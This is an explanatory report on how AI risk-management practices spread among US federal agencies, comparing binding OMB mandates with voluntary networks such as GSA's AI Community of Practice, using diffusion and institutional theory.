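# Communities of practice and binding mandates: how AI risk-management practice spreads through the US federal government

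## Who sets the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) in much of their ordinary work. Clinicians at the Department of Veterans Affairs use it to help find nodules on lung scans, and NASA uses it to steer a rover on Mars, according to the White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*. Some of these systems affect a patient's treatment or a person's benefits, so their errors can harm people outside the agency. Managing that risk means testing a system before use, recording whom it could harm, monitoring its performance, training its operators, and giving the people it affects a way to appeal.

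Agencies can adopt AI risk-management practices voluntarily or because they are required to. Voluntary adoption happens when staff from different agencies meet, compare notes and reuse each other's documents, for instance through the AI Community of Practice, a government-wide network that cannot give orders. Binding requirements come from laws passed by Congress, executive orders (the president's written instructions to the executive branch) and memos from the White House budget office. If informal networks can spread risk management between agencies, good practice can spread with little effort and before any rule requires it. If they can't, agencies will probably do little more than the current administration requires.

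### What a "use case" is

Federal rules apply to individual AI use cases, not to pieces of software. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memos bind agencies, set out the working definition in its *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024). A use case is a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve its decisions or provide the public with a particular benefit. Planned uses count as well as current ones.

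An agency employee might ask a staff chatbot to shorten a memo or find the right paragraph in a handbook. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has named better written communication and easier access to information among the possible benefits of such tools. The chatbot will sometimes be wrong, but the employee can usually see the mistake and fix it, and nobody's rights depend on the draft.

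A face-matching tool compares a photograph submitted by an officer with a store of known faces and returns the most likely matches. A false match can lead officers to question or detain someone who has done nothing wrong, and that person may never learn that software was involved. Current federal rules treat this tool very differently from the previous one. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo by OMB director Russell Vought that officials usually cite as M-25-21, sets out those rules. It lists several sources of risk that apply to face matching, including inaccurate outputs, outputs that discriminate on a protected characteristic, and people who deliberately trick a system into misclassifying what it sees. It also lists the use of AI where people reasonably expect a human to be primarily responsible, and most people would expect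 that of a decision to detain them.

Vought's memo lists face matching by law enforcement among the uses that agencies must presume to be "high-impact", a label that triggers mandatory safeguards. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Having an officer review the match does not by itself remove the label. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing, for example by arguing that a match is one lead among several and so not a principal basis for any such decision.

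Whether software gets the label depends on how it is used. A chatbot that tidies up emails is low-risk, but it would be on the same list as face matching if immigration staff relied on it to prepare risk assessments of asylum seekers. Vought's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, though he adds that technical simplicity alone does not exclude a system.

By late 2026, government pages also use the term "SI", for "super intelligence". President Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the White House as saying that the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing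 capabilities of these technologies". In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the federal term covers whatever an existing statute already defines as AI, including simple chatbots.

The change from "AI" to "super intelligence" (SI) is one of wording, as Dickey observes in *AI by any other name?* (2026). Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), and M-25-21 still uses "AI". The executive order also started work on a new legal definition of SI, which could eventually change what the term covers. Giella found both terms on several departments' websites, sometimes on the same page.

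### Who can order, who can advise, who can only report

Congress and the president have the highest authority over how federal agencies use AI, but OMB writes the detailed instructions. Its director sends the heads of all executive departments and agencies a memo setting out what they must do and by when. The memo M-25-21 covers independent regulatory agencies, which the president's 2020 order on agency AI had left out.

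OMB has a central role, but many other bodies are also involved. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), GAO counted 94 current AI requirements in laws, orders and guidance that applied across the government or had government-wide effects, and OMB was responsible for 15 of them. GAO also counted ten oversight and advisory groups with some role in the work.

Each agency must name a chief AI officer, who can also give orders, but only within that agency. The officer keeps the agency's yearly list of AI uses, tracks the high-impact ones and oversees compliance. The officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular system but cannot delegate that power. At the largest agencies the officer must be a senior executive, though agency heads may choose someone who already holds another position, such as the chief information officer, if that person has significant AI expertise.

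In 2025 the White House described chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", a role in tension with their responsibility for making sure that unsafe systems are switched off. They meet in an interagency council that OMB chairs.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and runs shared services for the rest of the government, can advise other departments on AI but cannot order them to, for example, test a face-matching tool. It runs the AI Community of Practice, and by law it also maintains an AI Center of Excellence, whose tasks include convening people from agencies and industry and advising agencies on buying and using AI. Vought lists the community in a footnote to M-25-21 as one of the existing channels through which agencies might share code and models.

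The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, gives more technical advice. Congress directed it to develop a risk management framework for trustworthy AI, and it also publishes standards and guidelines. These are voluntary, as Wiley Rein notes. An agency may base its whole process on the framework or ignore it, unless another authority requires its use.

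GAO can examine agencies, publish its findings and recommend changes, but it cannot force agencies to make them. In December 2023 it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on carrying out federal AI requirements. Ten of the agencies agreed with them. By July 2025, according to GAO, three agencies had carried out four of the recommendations, and the other 16 agencies had carried out none. OMB officials declined to meet the auditors for the 2025 report and did not respond to a request for comments on the draft. A GAO finding changes an agency's behavior only if somebody with more power takes it up, such as members of Congress, who read GAO's reports and can act on them.

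### What falls outside these rules

M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that broadly includes systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons. Those systems have separate rules. In 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that replaced one from the Biden administration, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

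The Department of Defense has a narrower exemption than the intelligence agencies. Intelligence agencies are fully exempt from the safeguards for high-impact AI, although OMB encourages them to follow the safeguards. The Department of Defense need not list its individual AI uses, but the safeguards apply to any high-impact AI it uses outside national security systems. Its compliance is therefore harder for outsiders to see than a civilian department's.

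M-25-21 also does not bind private AI developers. It "governs only agencies' own use of AI" and creates no rights or obligations for the public, so its duties fall on the agency that uses a model, not the company that trained it. The memo may still affect companies, because agencies can write their own duties into contracts. *OMB directs agencies to accelerate AI adoption and devise governance strategy*, a Jones Day article on Mondaq, makes much the same point about government contractors.

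The memo also does not apply when an agency examines someone else's AI as a regulator. In Vought's example, an AI tool is out of scope when an agency evaluates it to find out whether it breaks the law, but in scope when the agency uses it to assess a different target.

### How the rules took shape, 2020 to 2025

Almost all of the binding framework dates from a period of less than five years.

- **December 2020:** President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set common principles for how agencies design, buy and use AI. The same month Congress passed the AI in Government Act as part of a spending bill. Among other things, the act required OMB to write guidance for agencies.
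- **December 2022:** Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act inside the annual defense bill. It wrote the inventory of AI uses into law.
- **October 2023:** President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, with more than 100 requirements for agencies.
- **March 2024:** OMB issued memo M-24-10, which required safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety. A companion memo on buying AI, M-24-18, followed in September.
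- **January 2025:** President Trump, back in office, revoked Executive Order 14110. Days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which called for a revision of both OMB memos.
- **April 2025:** OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, and M-24-18 with a new buying memo, M-25-22. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document safeguards for their high-impact AI.

Mandates can take years to reach agencies. Congress asked for OMB's guidance in December 2020, and agencies received it in March 2024. When GAO checked in late 2023, agencies could not write their required plans for complying with the guidance because OMB had not yet issued it.

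The revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 did not undo what agencies had already done under it, as Brookings explains in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. M-24-10 stayed in place until OMB replaced it in April. Brookings judged the new memo's guidance similar to that of the old one. The White House, by contrast, said it was replacing a risk-averse approach with a "forward-leaning" one.

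Both descriptions are partly right. The new memo puts far more weight on speed and on removing barriers, and it merges the two earlier categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, into a single high-impact one. But the chief AI officers, the inventories and the mandatory safeguards all survived a hostile change of president, partly because some of these duties are required by statute. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites a statute, as well as an executive order and a memo, as the basis for the yearly inventory, so an administration would need Congress to end it. The safeguards are less protected, because the 2020 act requires OMB to update its guidance by April 2027 and every two years after that until 2037, but leaves OMB considerable discretion over what the guidance requires.

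These dates also make it hard to credit one channel or the other. GSA launched its community in 2019, about a year before Executive Order 13960, so the network has worked alongside binding orders for nearly all of its existence. An agency that tested its AI carefully in 2025 may have learned how from colleagues elsewhere, may have been following M-25-21, or quite possibly both. The period before March 2024 is probably more informative, because agencies then had general principles to follow but no OMB memo with a specific list of safeguards and a deadline.

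## How a practice spreads from one agency to another

Suppose one department works out a good way to test a face-matching tool on dark or blurred photographs before officers rely on it, and a second department starts running the same test a year later. An analyst there may have heard about it from a colleague in the first department, OMB may have ordered every agency to test such tools, or both departments may have hired statisticians who learned the same methods at university. The number of departments that test would be the same in all three cases, but only in the first would the practice have spread through an informal network.

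### What makes a group a community of practice

The anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger coined the term "community of practice" while studying apprenticeship. Most of the learning in an apprenticeship happens among journeymen and more advanced apprentices, although people usually picture an apprentice learning from a master, according to Wenger-Trayner and Wenger-Trayner (2015) in *Communities of practice* (Wenger now publishes under that name). Lave and Wenger needed a word for this group. Their 1991 book, *Situated Learning*, never defines the term precisely, as Cox (2005) points out in *What are communities of practice?*, a comparison of four founding texts. In 1998 Wenger defined a community of practice as a group whose members work closely together on something they regard as their own undertaking and build up a common repertoire as they go.

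As the term is now generally used, a community of practice has three parts. Its members share a subject (theorists call it the domain), such as testing AI systems before use. They know one another and talk regularly, so each has someone to call when a test gives a strange result. They also have a practice, meaning shared tools, stories and habits for dealing with recurring problems. One example would be a checklist that one member wrote after a failed launch and the others now use without thinking about it.

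A group needs all three to be a community of practice. The claims processors at a large insurer do the same job, but Wenger-Trayner and Wenger-Trayner would not count them as one unless they interact and learn together. Nurses who meet for lunch in a hospital cafeteria may well be one without realizing it, because over the years their conversations become a main source of what they know about caring for patients.

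Snyder and Briggs (2003), in *Communities of Practice*, a report for the IBM Center for The Business of Government, brought the idea to federal managers. They kept the three parts and added a sponsor, an agency that pays for travel, runs the calls and gives the group some official standing. They argue that nobody can mandate participation, because members who are ordered to join are less likely to share what they know, build trust, or use what they learn.

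Lave and Wenger were describing groups that grow by themselves around a craft, whereas managers set up sponsored federal networks. Cox dates the shift toward managed groups to a 2002 handbook that Wenger wrote with two co-authors, one of them the same William Snyder, and calls the idea that managers should foster such groups "a fundamental redefinition of the concept". An agency that gives a group the name, a budget and a web page has created the conditions for a community of practice, but one may not form. Wenger's 1998 book lists fourteen signs that help to tell whether it has. Attendance is not among them, but they include members starting to discuss a problem without preamble, knowing who can help with what, and having their own jargon and inside jokes.

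Agencies may need such a group even if OMB writes good instructions. The best-known argument for this comes from a 1991 paper by John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, which drew on an ethnography of Xerox photocopier repairmen. The repairmen found the company's manuals inadequate and fixed difficult machines by telling each other stories about earlier faults. Brown and Duguid concluded that all official accounts of work leave gaps that people on the job must fill together. Cox is less sure that the case generalizes, because the Xerox manuals were unusually bad and the repairmen had unsupervised time and places to meet. Xerox later turned the repairmen's tips into a database of problems, causes and solutions, and its users seem to have been satisfied with it. On that reading, a community is most useful while the written guidance is poor, and some of what it learns can later be used without it.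 Federal AI testing is probably still at that early stage, since a memo can require a test without explaining how to run one on a particular tool.

### Task forces, mailing lists and councils

Task forces and teams can look like communities of practice. A task force exists to finish a job, such as drafting a department's AI policy, and dissolves when the job is done. In The Systems Thinker's *Communities of Practice*, Wenger distinguishes a community of practice, which is defined by knowledge, from a team, which is defined by a task. The community takes longer to form and can outlive any project.

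A mailing list is one tool a community may use. Snyder and Briggs found mailing lists good for announcements and low-key questions and answers, alongside monthly or twice-monthly calls, site visits, joint projects and a gathering about once a year. Members said that meeting face to face made them comfortable asking for help by phone afterwards. Subscribers who only receive messages may not know anyone else on the list, so the number of subscribers measures how far announcements reach but is weak evidence of learning.

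Members of a council of officials belong because of their post, as chief AI officers do on the Chief AI Officers Council. OMB chairs that council and also issues memos that bind the members' agencies, so members have reasons to be careful about what they admit in meetings. A council can still become more like a community if its members come to trust each other, and Snyder and Briggs concede that the boundaries between types of network are fuzzy.

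A council can also sponsor a community. In the fall of 2001 a working group of the federal Chief Information Officers Council backed the e-Regulation Community of Practice, about 30 specialists in information technology and records from departments including Defense, Interior, Agriculture and Transportation. They met every two months to demonstrate tools and compare their experience with electronic filing systems. A government-wide mandate already required their agencies to move records from paper to electronic form, so the group worked on how to do it. This fits Wenger's point in The Systems Thinker that "it is the community — not the mandate — that produces the practice".

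### What passes between members

The most detailed example in Snyder and Briggs of a practice spreading comes from policing. SafeCities, one of three networks that staff of Vice President Gore's reinventing-government office set up from 1998 on, linked local coalitions working against gun violence. The police chief of High Point, North Carolina, told its launch meeting how his city had halved firearm homicides by focusing both enforcement and rehabilitation on its most violent individuals. Members approached him afterwards and asked to visit. Teams from Indiana and Michigan went to High Point, met their counterparts, learned about the pitfalls, and adapted the program at home.

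Snyder and Briggs interpret this as a chain in which relationships make learning possible, learning gives people new skills, and those skills lead to better results. They could document the chain only as far as the skills, because Indiana and Michigan had no definitive results when they collected their data. One participant said the High Point visit added ideas and motivation to an initiative that had already been in planning for a year, so the network may have sped up a change that would have happened anyway. Snyder had been a consultant to the networks he was studying, which gave him good access but also a reason to view them favorably.

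The interviews are more convincing on what people will tell each other. One member said he was comfortable calling another police chief about the "downsides that you may not hear on the teleconferences". An agency whose AI tool has failed a test is unlikely to announce it, but an analyst there might well warn a friend who is about to buy the same product. Agencies cannot get that kind of information from orders. Federal staff may not share it freely, however. Wenger-Trayner and Wenger-Trayner note that bureaucratic formality can get in the way of open exchange.

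### Orders, imitation and professional norms

Organizations end up doing the same things for reasons besides learning from friends. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that sensible efforts to change organizations in one field paradoxically make them more alike. They attributed this to three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from those with power over the organization. Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy others when nobody knows what works. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members carry the same training and standards from one employer to the next.

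Forty years later Powell (2023), in a lecture also titled *The Iron Cage Revisited*, condensed the argument and attached a condition to each part. Where competition is fierce, organizations grow alike because only those of a certain kind survive. Where competition is weaker and the field is well structured, the three pressures apply. Coercion then makes organizations alike if they answer to common sources of formal or informal regulation, imitation does so if success is ambiguous or unpredictable, and professional norms do so if the field has active professions or certification.

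Federal agencies fit this picture rather well. They do not compete for customers, and the White House is the clear center of their field. Coercive pressure comes from statutes, executive orders and OMB memos. Agencies can imitate one another through the AI Community of Practice and ordinary contact between staff, and they have good reason to, since few can say with confidence what an adequate test of an AI system looks like. The statisticians, auditors, privacy lawyers and security engineers whom agencies hire bring professional norms with them, and NIST's voluntary framework gives those professions a common vocabulary.

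Organizations can grow alike without a mandate or direct contact with one another. *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells a case that DiMaggio and Powell observed at WNET, the New York public television station, after the Reagan administration cut its funding. The station wanted to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington, and DiMaggio and Powell counted this pressure as coercive although nobody had ordered the station to do anything. GAO's reports may put similar pressure on agencies, since Congress votes on their budgets. WNET also hired consultants, who recommended a more top-down structure, and the station came to look like any other broadcaster. DiMaggio and Powell compared such consultants to Johnny Appleseed because they spread a few standard models across the country. A contractor who sold the same AI governance package to five departments would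 have the same effect, even if the departments' own staff had no contact with one another.

A single group can also exert more than one kind of pressure. Members of a community of practice may first copy a colleague's checklist because they are unsure what to do, which is imitation. If, after some years, they would be embarrassed to launch a system without it, the checklist has become a professional norm. In his lecture, Powell proposed convening, meaning agenda-setting, as an additional mechanism, which fairly describes what GSA does when it decides which topics a government-wide network will discuss. He also asked what happens when the pressures conflict. Federal AI is a current example, since an administration can order agencies to adopt AI faster while the profession's habits call for slower and more thorough testing.

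### A model of spread

The difference between an order and imitation shows up in timing, and a simple model makes it visible. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published it in 1969 to forecast sales of new consumer products. Let F be the share of agencies that have adopted a practice by time t. Then

F′(t) = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The left side is the speed at which the share grows. On the right, 1 − F is the share that has yet to adopt, and p + qF is the rate at which those agencies come over. The constant p stands for outside push, which acts on an agency whatever the others are doing. The constant q stands for imitation, and because F multiplies it, it has no force until somebody has adopted and grows stronger with every agency that does. Starting from zero adopters, the equation has an exact solution:

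F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

This example uses the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, with t measured in years. The values of p and q were chosen to make the contrast clear and do not come from federal data. In the imitation-led case, p is 0.02 and q is 0.4. In the order-led case, p is 0.8 and q is zero, so the solution reduces to F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.8t).

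| Years since the start | Imitation-led: agencies that have adopted | Order-led: agencies that have adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | about 13 |
| 3 | about 3 | about 22 |
| 5 | about 6 | about 24 |
| 7 | about 11 | about 24 |
| 10 | about 18 | about 24 |

Under imitation, few agencies adopt in the first years. Holdouts initially adopt at a rate of 2% a year, which for 24 agencies means about one adoption every two years. When half have adopted, the rate is 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 22% a year. Adoption is fastest at about seven years, then slows as holdouts become scarce, which gives the curve its S shape. Under the order, adoption is fastest on the first day and slows from then on.

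If these numbers were even roughly right, a voluntary network would look like a failure after three years and a moderate success after ten. But the model simplifies by assuming that every agency eventually adopts the practice, that each is equally exposed to all the others, and that none later drops the practice. The last assumption is doubtful for practices that rest on an executive order, because the next president can revoke it.

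### Why the shape of a curve proves little

An S-shaped curve in the number of agencies with a given practice each year does not show that the agencies learned from one another. In 2001, Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien returned to a study from the 1950s and 1960s of how doctors in four Midwestern towns took up the antibiotic tetracycline. Generations of researchers had cited it as evidence that new practices spread through social ties. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added data on how heavily drug companies had advertised, the effect of social contagion disappeared. The doctors had been responding to a common outside push that changed in strength over time.

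A White House memo could have the same effect as the advertisers. If OMB ordered 24 agencies to write impact assessments and each worked entirely alone, some with spare staff might finish early, most might take about three years, and a few might get stuck in legal review. If 2 agencies finished in the first year and 5, 10, 5 and 2 in the following years, the running total would be 2, 7, 17, 22 and 24, which is an S-curve produced without any imitation. An order that agencies took more seriously as its deadline approached would produce a similar curve. The order-led case in the table has its simple shape only because every agency in the model gets the same constant push from the first day.

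Similar documents don't prove that a practice spread from one agency to another. *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling* observes that many researchers have treated similarity among organizations as a cause of diffusion, when DiMaggio and Powell meant it as a possible result. If a dozen departments have almost identical AI policies, something has spread, but they may have copied each other, hired the same contractor or all paraphrased the same memo.

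Separating the channels requires knowing who was in contact with whom and when each order took effect. The most useful comparison would be between agencies under the same order, some with staff in the network and some without. Even that comparison is imperfect, because agencies choose whether to send staff, and those that care most about testing are likely both to join and to test.

### Adoption on paper and adoption in practice

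Organizations seldom adopt a practice in the yes-or-no way the discussion so far has assumed. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguish an organization's formal structure (its offices, policies and stated procedures) from what its people do all day. They argue that organizations adopt much of this structure because the society around them expects it, rather than to control the work, as was usually assumed. An organization with the expected offices and procedures looks responsible and keeps its funding, whether or not the procedures do any good.

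A general rule may require a procedure that doesn't fit the system at hand, or two requirements may contradict each other. Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations respond by "decoupling." They keep the formal structure in place for outsiders, let staff do the work as they think best, and avoid inspecting the gap between the two closely, since that would only put the failures on record. Outsiders often go along with this because it is easier for a supervising body to accept a certificate than to inspect the work behind it.

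They expected the most decoupling where results are hard to judge, and named government bureaucracies among their examples. AI safeguards seem especially prone to it. Anyone can check that an impact assessment exists, but judging whether it was thorough takes an expert, access to the system and probably several days. An agency with forty assessments due and six people to write them will be under strong pressure to fill in the forms without assessing the systems thoroughly.

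Meyer and Rowan's 1977 paper sets out propositions for others to test. They took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse overall, and they did not think the people in them were frauds. Staff who believe in the formal commitments often work hard behind the scenes to get good results, and a conscientious employee can cite a policy even if it was first adopted for appearances.

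Walter Powell returned to the question in 2012 with Patricia Bromley, and they described a second gap. In the first, an organization has a policy that nobody follows. In the second, people follow the policy faithfully, but it has little to do with the goal. For example, an agency might run the required test on every system and record every score, but never delay a launch because of a score. Bromley and Powell thought this second gap was becoming more common as outsiders demanded more evidence of compliance. For AI, it is harder to spot than the first because the agency did run the tests it recorded.

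### Four levels of adoption

We can use these two gaps to sort the evidence on agencies by how far a practice has got. One example is the rule that an agency should test a face-matching tool before officers use it.

1. **Staff know of the practice.** Someone has attended a session on testing such tools or read a guide to it. The evidence is attendance lists, downloads and surveys.
2. **The agency writes it into policy.** A directive says that no one may launch a face-matching tool without a test, or a form has a box for it. The evidence is published policies and plans.
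3. **Staff carry it out.** They run the tool on realistic photographs and record how often it is wrong. The evidence is test records, or an auditor who has seen them.
4. **It changes a decision.** Because of the results the agency delays the launch, restricts the tool to clear images, or drops it. The evidence is a decision that would have gone differently without the test, and such evidence is scarce.

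The second level is adoption on paper, which includes ticking a box for a test that was not done. Adoption in practice begins at the third level and is complete only when the results can affect what the agency does. Meyer and Rowan's gap lies between the second and third levels, and the gap Bromley and Powell added lies between the third and fourth. An agency at the fourth level can still change a decision for the worse.

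A practice does not have to move through these levels in order. An OMB order usually starts at the second level, because issuing a policy is the quickest way for an agency to comply, and the work may change later or not at all. A community of practice starts at the first level and can skip to the third when an analyst learns a method from a colleague and uses it the next week, without any policy. Counts of published policies therefore tend to overstate the effect of orders and miss some of the effect of networks. Counts of event attendance overstate the effect of networks, because they include people who listened and then changed nothing.

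## The GSA AI Community of Practice

The AI Community of Practice started in the autumn of 2019 with a mailing list and a kickoff event at GSA. Steven Babitch, who headed GSA's AI portfolio, led it. Its sponsors were Suzette Kent, the federal chief information officer, and Anil Cheriyan, director of GSA's Technology Transformation Services, which helps agencies modernize their IT. At the kickoff, attendees discussed chatbots and the use of AI in making grants, and the organizers introduced a framework for judging whether a problem suits AI, according to Babitch's *GSA Launches Artificial Intelligence Community of Practice*.

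GSA now gives a later founding date, 2020, on its *About the community* page (updated November 2026). Its *Artificial Intelligence Community of Practice Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2023* also gives 2020, and credits the AI in Government Act, which became law 14 months after the kickoff. *5 essential elements for a successful artificial intelligence community of practice* (Freeman, Mohamed and Ewing, 2024) keeps the 2019 date, which matches the launch announcement. If 2019 is right, the act cannot have created the network, though it may have given it a firmer basis.

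### Who runs it and who may join

The network has since moved within GSA to two policy offices, the Office of Governmentwide Policy and the Office of Technology Policy. An executive steering committee meets at least monthly, leads the network and helps set its agenda. In November 2026 GSA listed seven members, from the Departments of Energy, Agriculture and State, the National Labor Relations Board, the National Science Foundation, OMB and GSA itself. Two of the seven were chief AI officers in June 2026, when GSA last gave their job titles, and most of the others worked in data or IT management. The fiscal 2023 committee had eight members, including two from universities, but the current list has no academics.

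OMB writes the binding memos, and its seat lets it see what staff find difficult. Its presence could also make members more guarded, as it could on the Chief AI Officers Council.

Only federal employees could join at first. By October 2026, GSA had opened membership to all government employees, including state, local and tribal ones, as well as contractors who support an agency's mission and people who work in academia. The main requirement is an email address from an eligible domain. Since at least October 2026, signing up for an event has also made a person a member, according to GSA's *Events and training*.

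### What members get

Members receive a newsletter and can attend a one-hour video meeting on the second Thursday of each month, with guest speakers, agency demonstrations and working sessions (GSA, *SI Community of Practice*). A member who attends every meeting spends about 12 hours a year with the network, not counting training.

Members are more likely to get to know one another in the smaller groups. In fiscal 2023 the network had three, on computer vision, natural language processing (software that handles human language) and responsible AI. Staff from the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Veterans Affairs led the responsible AI group, which was the closest to risk management. By about early 2025, GSA's *Community of Practice* no longer listed responsible AI among its "practice areas", which were generative AI, reinforcement learning, AI security, natural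 language processing and computer vision. By then GSA was using the term "working groups" for teams that help run the network, for example by planning events.

Members have had some reason to be guarded in writing. On an earlier page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Community*, GSA warned that everything they sent to the mailing list was subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records.

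### What it can ask of an agency

The network can invite agencies to send speakers, lend staff to a working group or share a tool, but no rule requires them to. The section of the *AI in Government Act of 2020* that set out GSA's advisory role was to expire after five years, in December 2025. GSA's current list of the network's legal authorities omits that act and cites the AI Training Act, two executive orders and the two OMB memos of April 2025.

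Of the network's activities, training has the firmest legal basis. The *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), or AI Training Act, requires OMB to provide AI training at least once a year, in coordination with GSA. The training is for civilian staff who manage programs, buy goods and services, or develop and test systems. It must cover the risks of AI, including discrimination and threats to privacy, and ways to reduce them. The act does not require anyone to attend, so it is hard to call the training, the network's most popular product, either purely voluntary or purely mandated.

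### How it grew

At the start of fiscal 2023, in October 2022, the network had 1,219 members. A year later it had 2,895, from 90 federal and local agencies. Of the 1,676 new members, 1,035 joined in September 2023, when Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI taught a six-session course for the network. GSA attributed the surge to the course.

By about early 2025, GSA reported over 12,000 members from more than 100 federal, state and local agencies. Training probably explains much of this jump too. GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024) reports that more than 14,000 people registered for a larger training series that the network and OMB ran from September 4 to October 29, 2024. Training did not automatically bring membership in 2023, when 4,842 federal employees attended the Stanford sessions and about a fifth as many people joined that month. If GSA had begun enrolling everyone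 who registered by early 2025, as it does now, most of the 12,000 members were people who had once signed up for a class.

The number of agencies grew far less than the number of members, so most of the growth came from agencies that already had someone in the network. The network's present size is unknown because GSA's pages about it from October and November 2026 give no member count.

### What GSA has counted

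The fiscal 2023 report is the fullest account of what the network produces. That year the network held 27 government-wide events, including a State Department demonstration of a customized chatbot. Its working groups published an AI governance toolkit and a set of data model cards. It also ran two competitions in which vendors presented AI products to agencies. The healthcare competition drew 53 entries and an audience of 164, and the competition on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, drew 88 entries and an audience of 236.

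GSA recorded 13,598 attendances across the six Stanford sessions. Of the people who came, 69% returned for at least one more session and 32% held leadership roles. The course had an 83% satisfaction rating. Readers opened 81% of the newsletters, a very high rate. In fiscal 2024 the network held 13 events, fewer than half as many as the year before, although it had far more members.

All of these figures are evidence only of the first level of adoption, where staff know of a practice. The entries in the annual report's "Outcomes" column are general statements. For instance, GSA wrote beside the number of members that AI literacy and awareness had increased, without any test of either. The network produced the toolkit, but counting it as adoption would require knowing which agencies used it. The AI Training Act requires OMB to be able to measure participation and collect feedback from participants,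 but not to find out whether anyone worked differently afterwards.

Two activities from 2026 come closer. GSA's *Mastering Agentic AI Systems* describes a nine-week course on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Its topics include evaluation, reliability and safety. Participants take a quiz of 10 to 20 questions before each session, and the instructor uses the results to correct misconceptions. These quizzes measure knowledge, which is better than measuring satisfaction. But participants get credit for the live session by being present for 50 minutes and answering three short quizzes, whether or not their answers are right.

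The other activity is a hackathon the network ran in the autumn of 2026, in which teams of government employees built prototype connections between AI applications and government data or services. Teams had to submit their testing methods, performance results and security considerations with their code, and judges score the quality of the testing. GSA's *Model Context Protocol Server and AI Agent Government Hackathon* estimates 40 hours of work per participant, half of it on evaluation and improvements. This is the best evidence of the third level, where staff carry out a practice, because participants have to test something and write down what they find. However, they work on prototypes in a sealed-off environment, with data that are already public, and none of the prototypes will go into public use. GSA has published nothing on whether the same people test their agencies' real systems with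 equal care.

The closest evidence for the fourth level, where a practice changes a decision, is a testimonial. Maria Patterson, a technology fellow at the Department of Labor, said that the cross-agency collaboration brought a diversity of thought that "has shaped my responsible AI work". That may well be true, but GSA does not say which system or decision changed as a result.

### From "thoughtful adoption" to "mission delivery"

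GSA has rewritten the network's purpose several times.

| When | Stated purpose | Words about risk |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | To accelerate the "thoughtful adoption" of AI | None beyond "thoughtful" |
| About early 2025 | To accelerate "responsible and thoughtful adoption" | "Responsible"; tools for "ethical" deployment |
| December 2025 | To support "the integration of AI into mission delivery" | "Responsible", "trustworthy" and "ethical"; tools should be "transparent, equitable, and secure" |
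| October and November 2026 | The same, with "SI" for "AI" | "Responsible", "trustworthy" and "ethical" |

Adoption is the goal in every version, and most references to risk are adjectives describing that adoption. No version includes testing, monitoring or a route of appeal among the things the network exists to spread. The number of adjectives grew until late 2025, when GSA still said on the main page that the network wanted AI tools to be transparent, equitable and secure. That sentence was gone from the main page by October 2026, but the longer statement of vision and mission, on a separate page, kept nearly all of its wording.

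The network has always been mainly about AI adoption, and by 2026 it was more openly so. Its events are a better guide to its priorities than its wording. Babitch told an audience in January 2020 that the network would try to fill gaps in areas including ethics, security and privacy (Federal Times, *What's in store for the GSA's AI community of practice*, 2020). It later ran a series of events on AI and privacy, and its 2024 training had tracks on buying AI, on leadership and policy, and on technical topics. GSA said all three tracks had safety and trustworthiness among their principles. In June 2026 the network co-sponsored a symposium on speeding up the adoption of generative AI, according to GSA's announcement, and in mid-October 2026 the only upcoming event on its calendar was a hackathon. The network still covers risk, but mostly as one topic in sessions about building and using AI.

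### What agencies told GAO about working together

GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) gives an outside view of cooperation between agencies. Between June 2024 and July 2025, GAO reviewed 12 agencies that had publicly reported using generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. It interviewed officials, collected documents, and compared the 2023 and 2024 AI use inventories of 11 of the agencies, leaving out the Department of Defense, which was exempt. Reported uses of generative AI at those 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

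Agencies described several joint efforts. A committee of the federal Chief Information Officers Council was leading work by GSA, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration on a common way to find and share AI resources. The Interior Department and the Forest Service were exploring generative AI for managing wildfires. GSA had held an earlier hackathon, in July 2024, on improving government websites, partly to make AI answers more reliable. These efforts mostly involved building or sharing AI, and GAO did not describe any joint work on testing or impact assessment.

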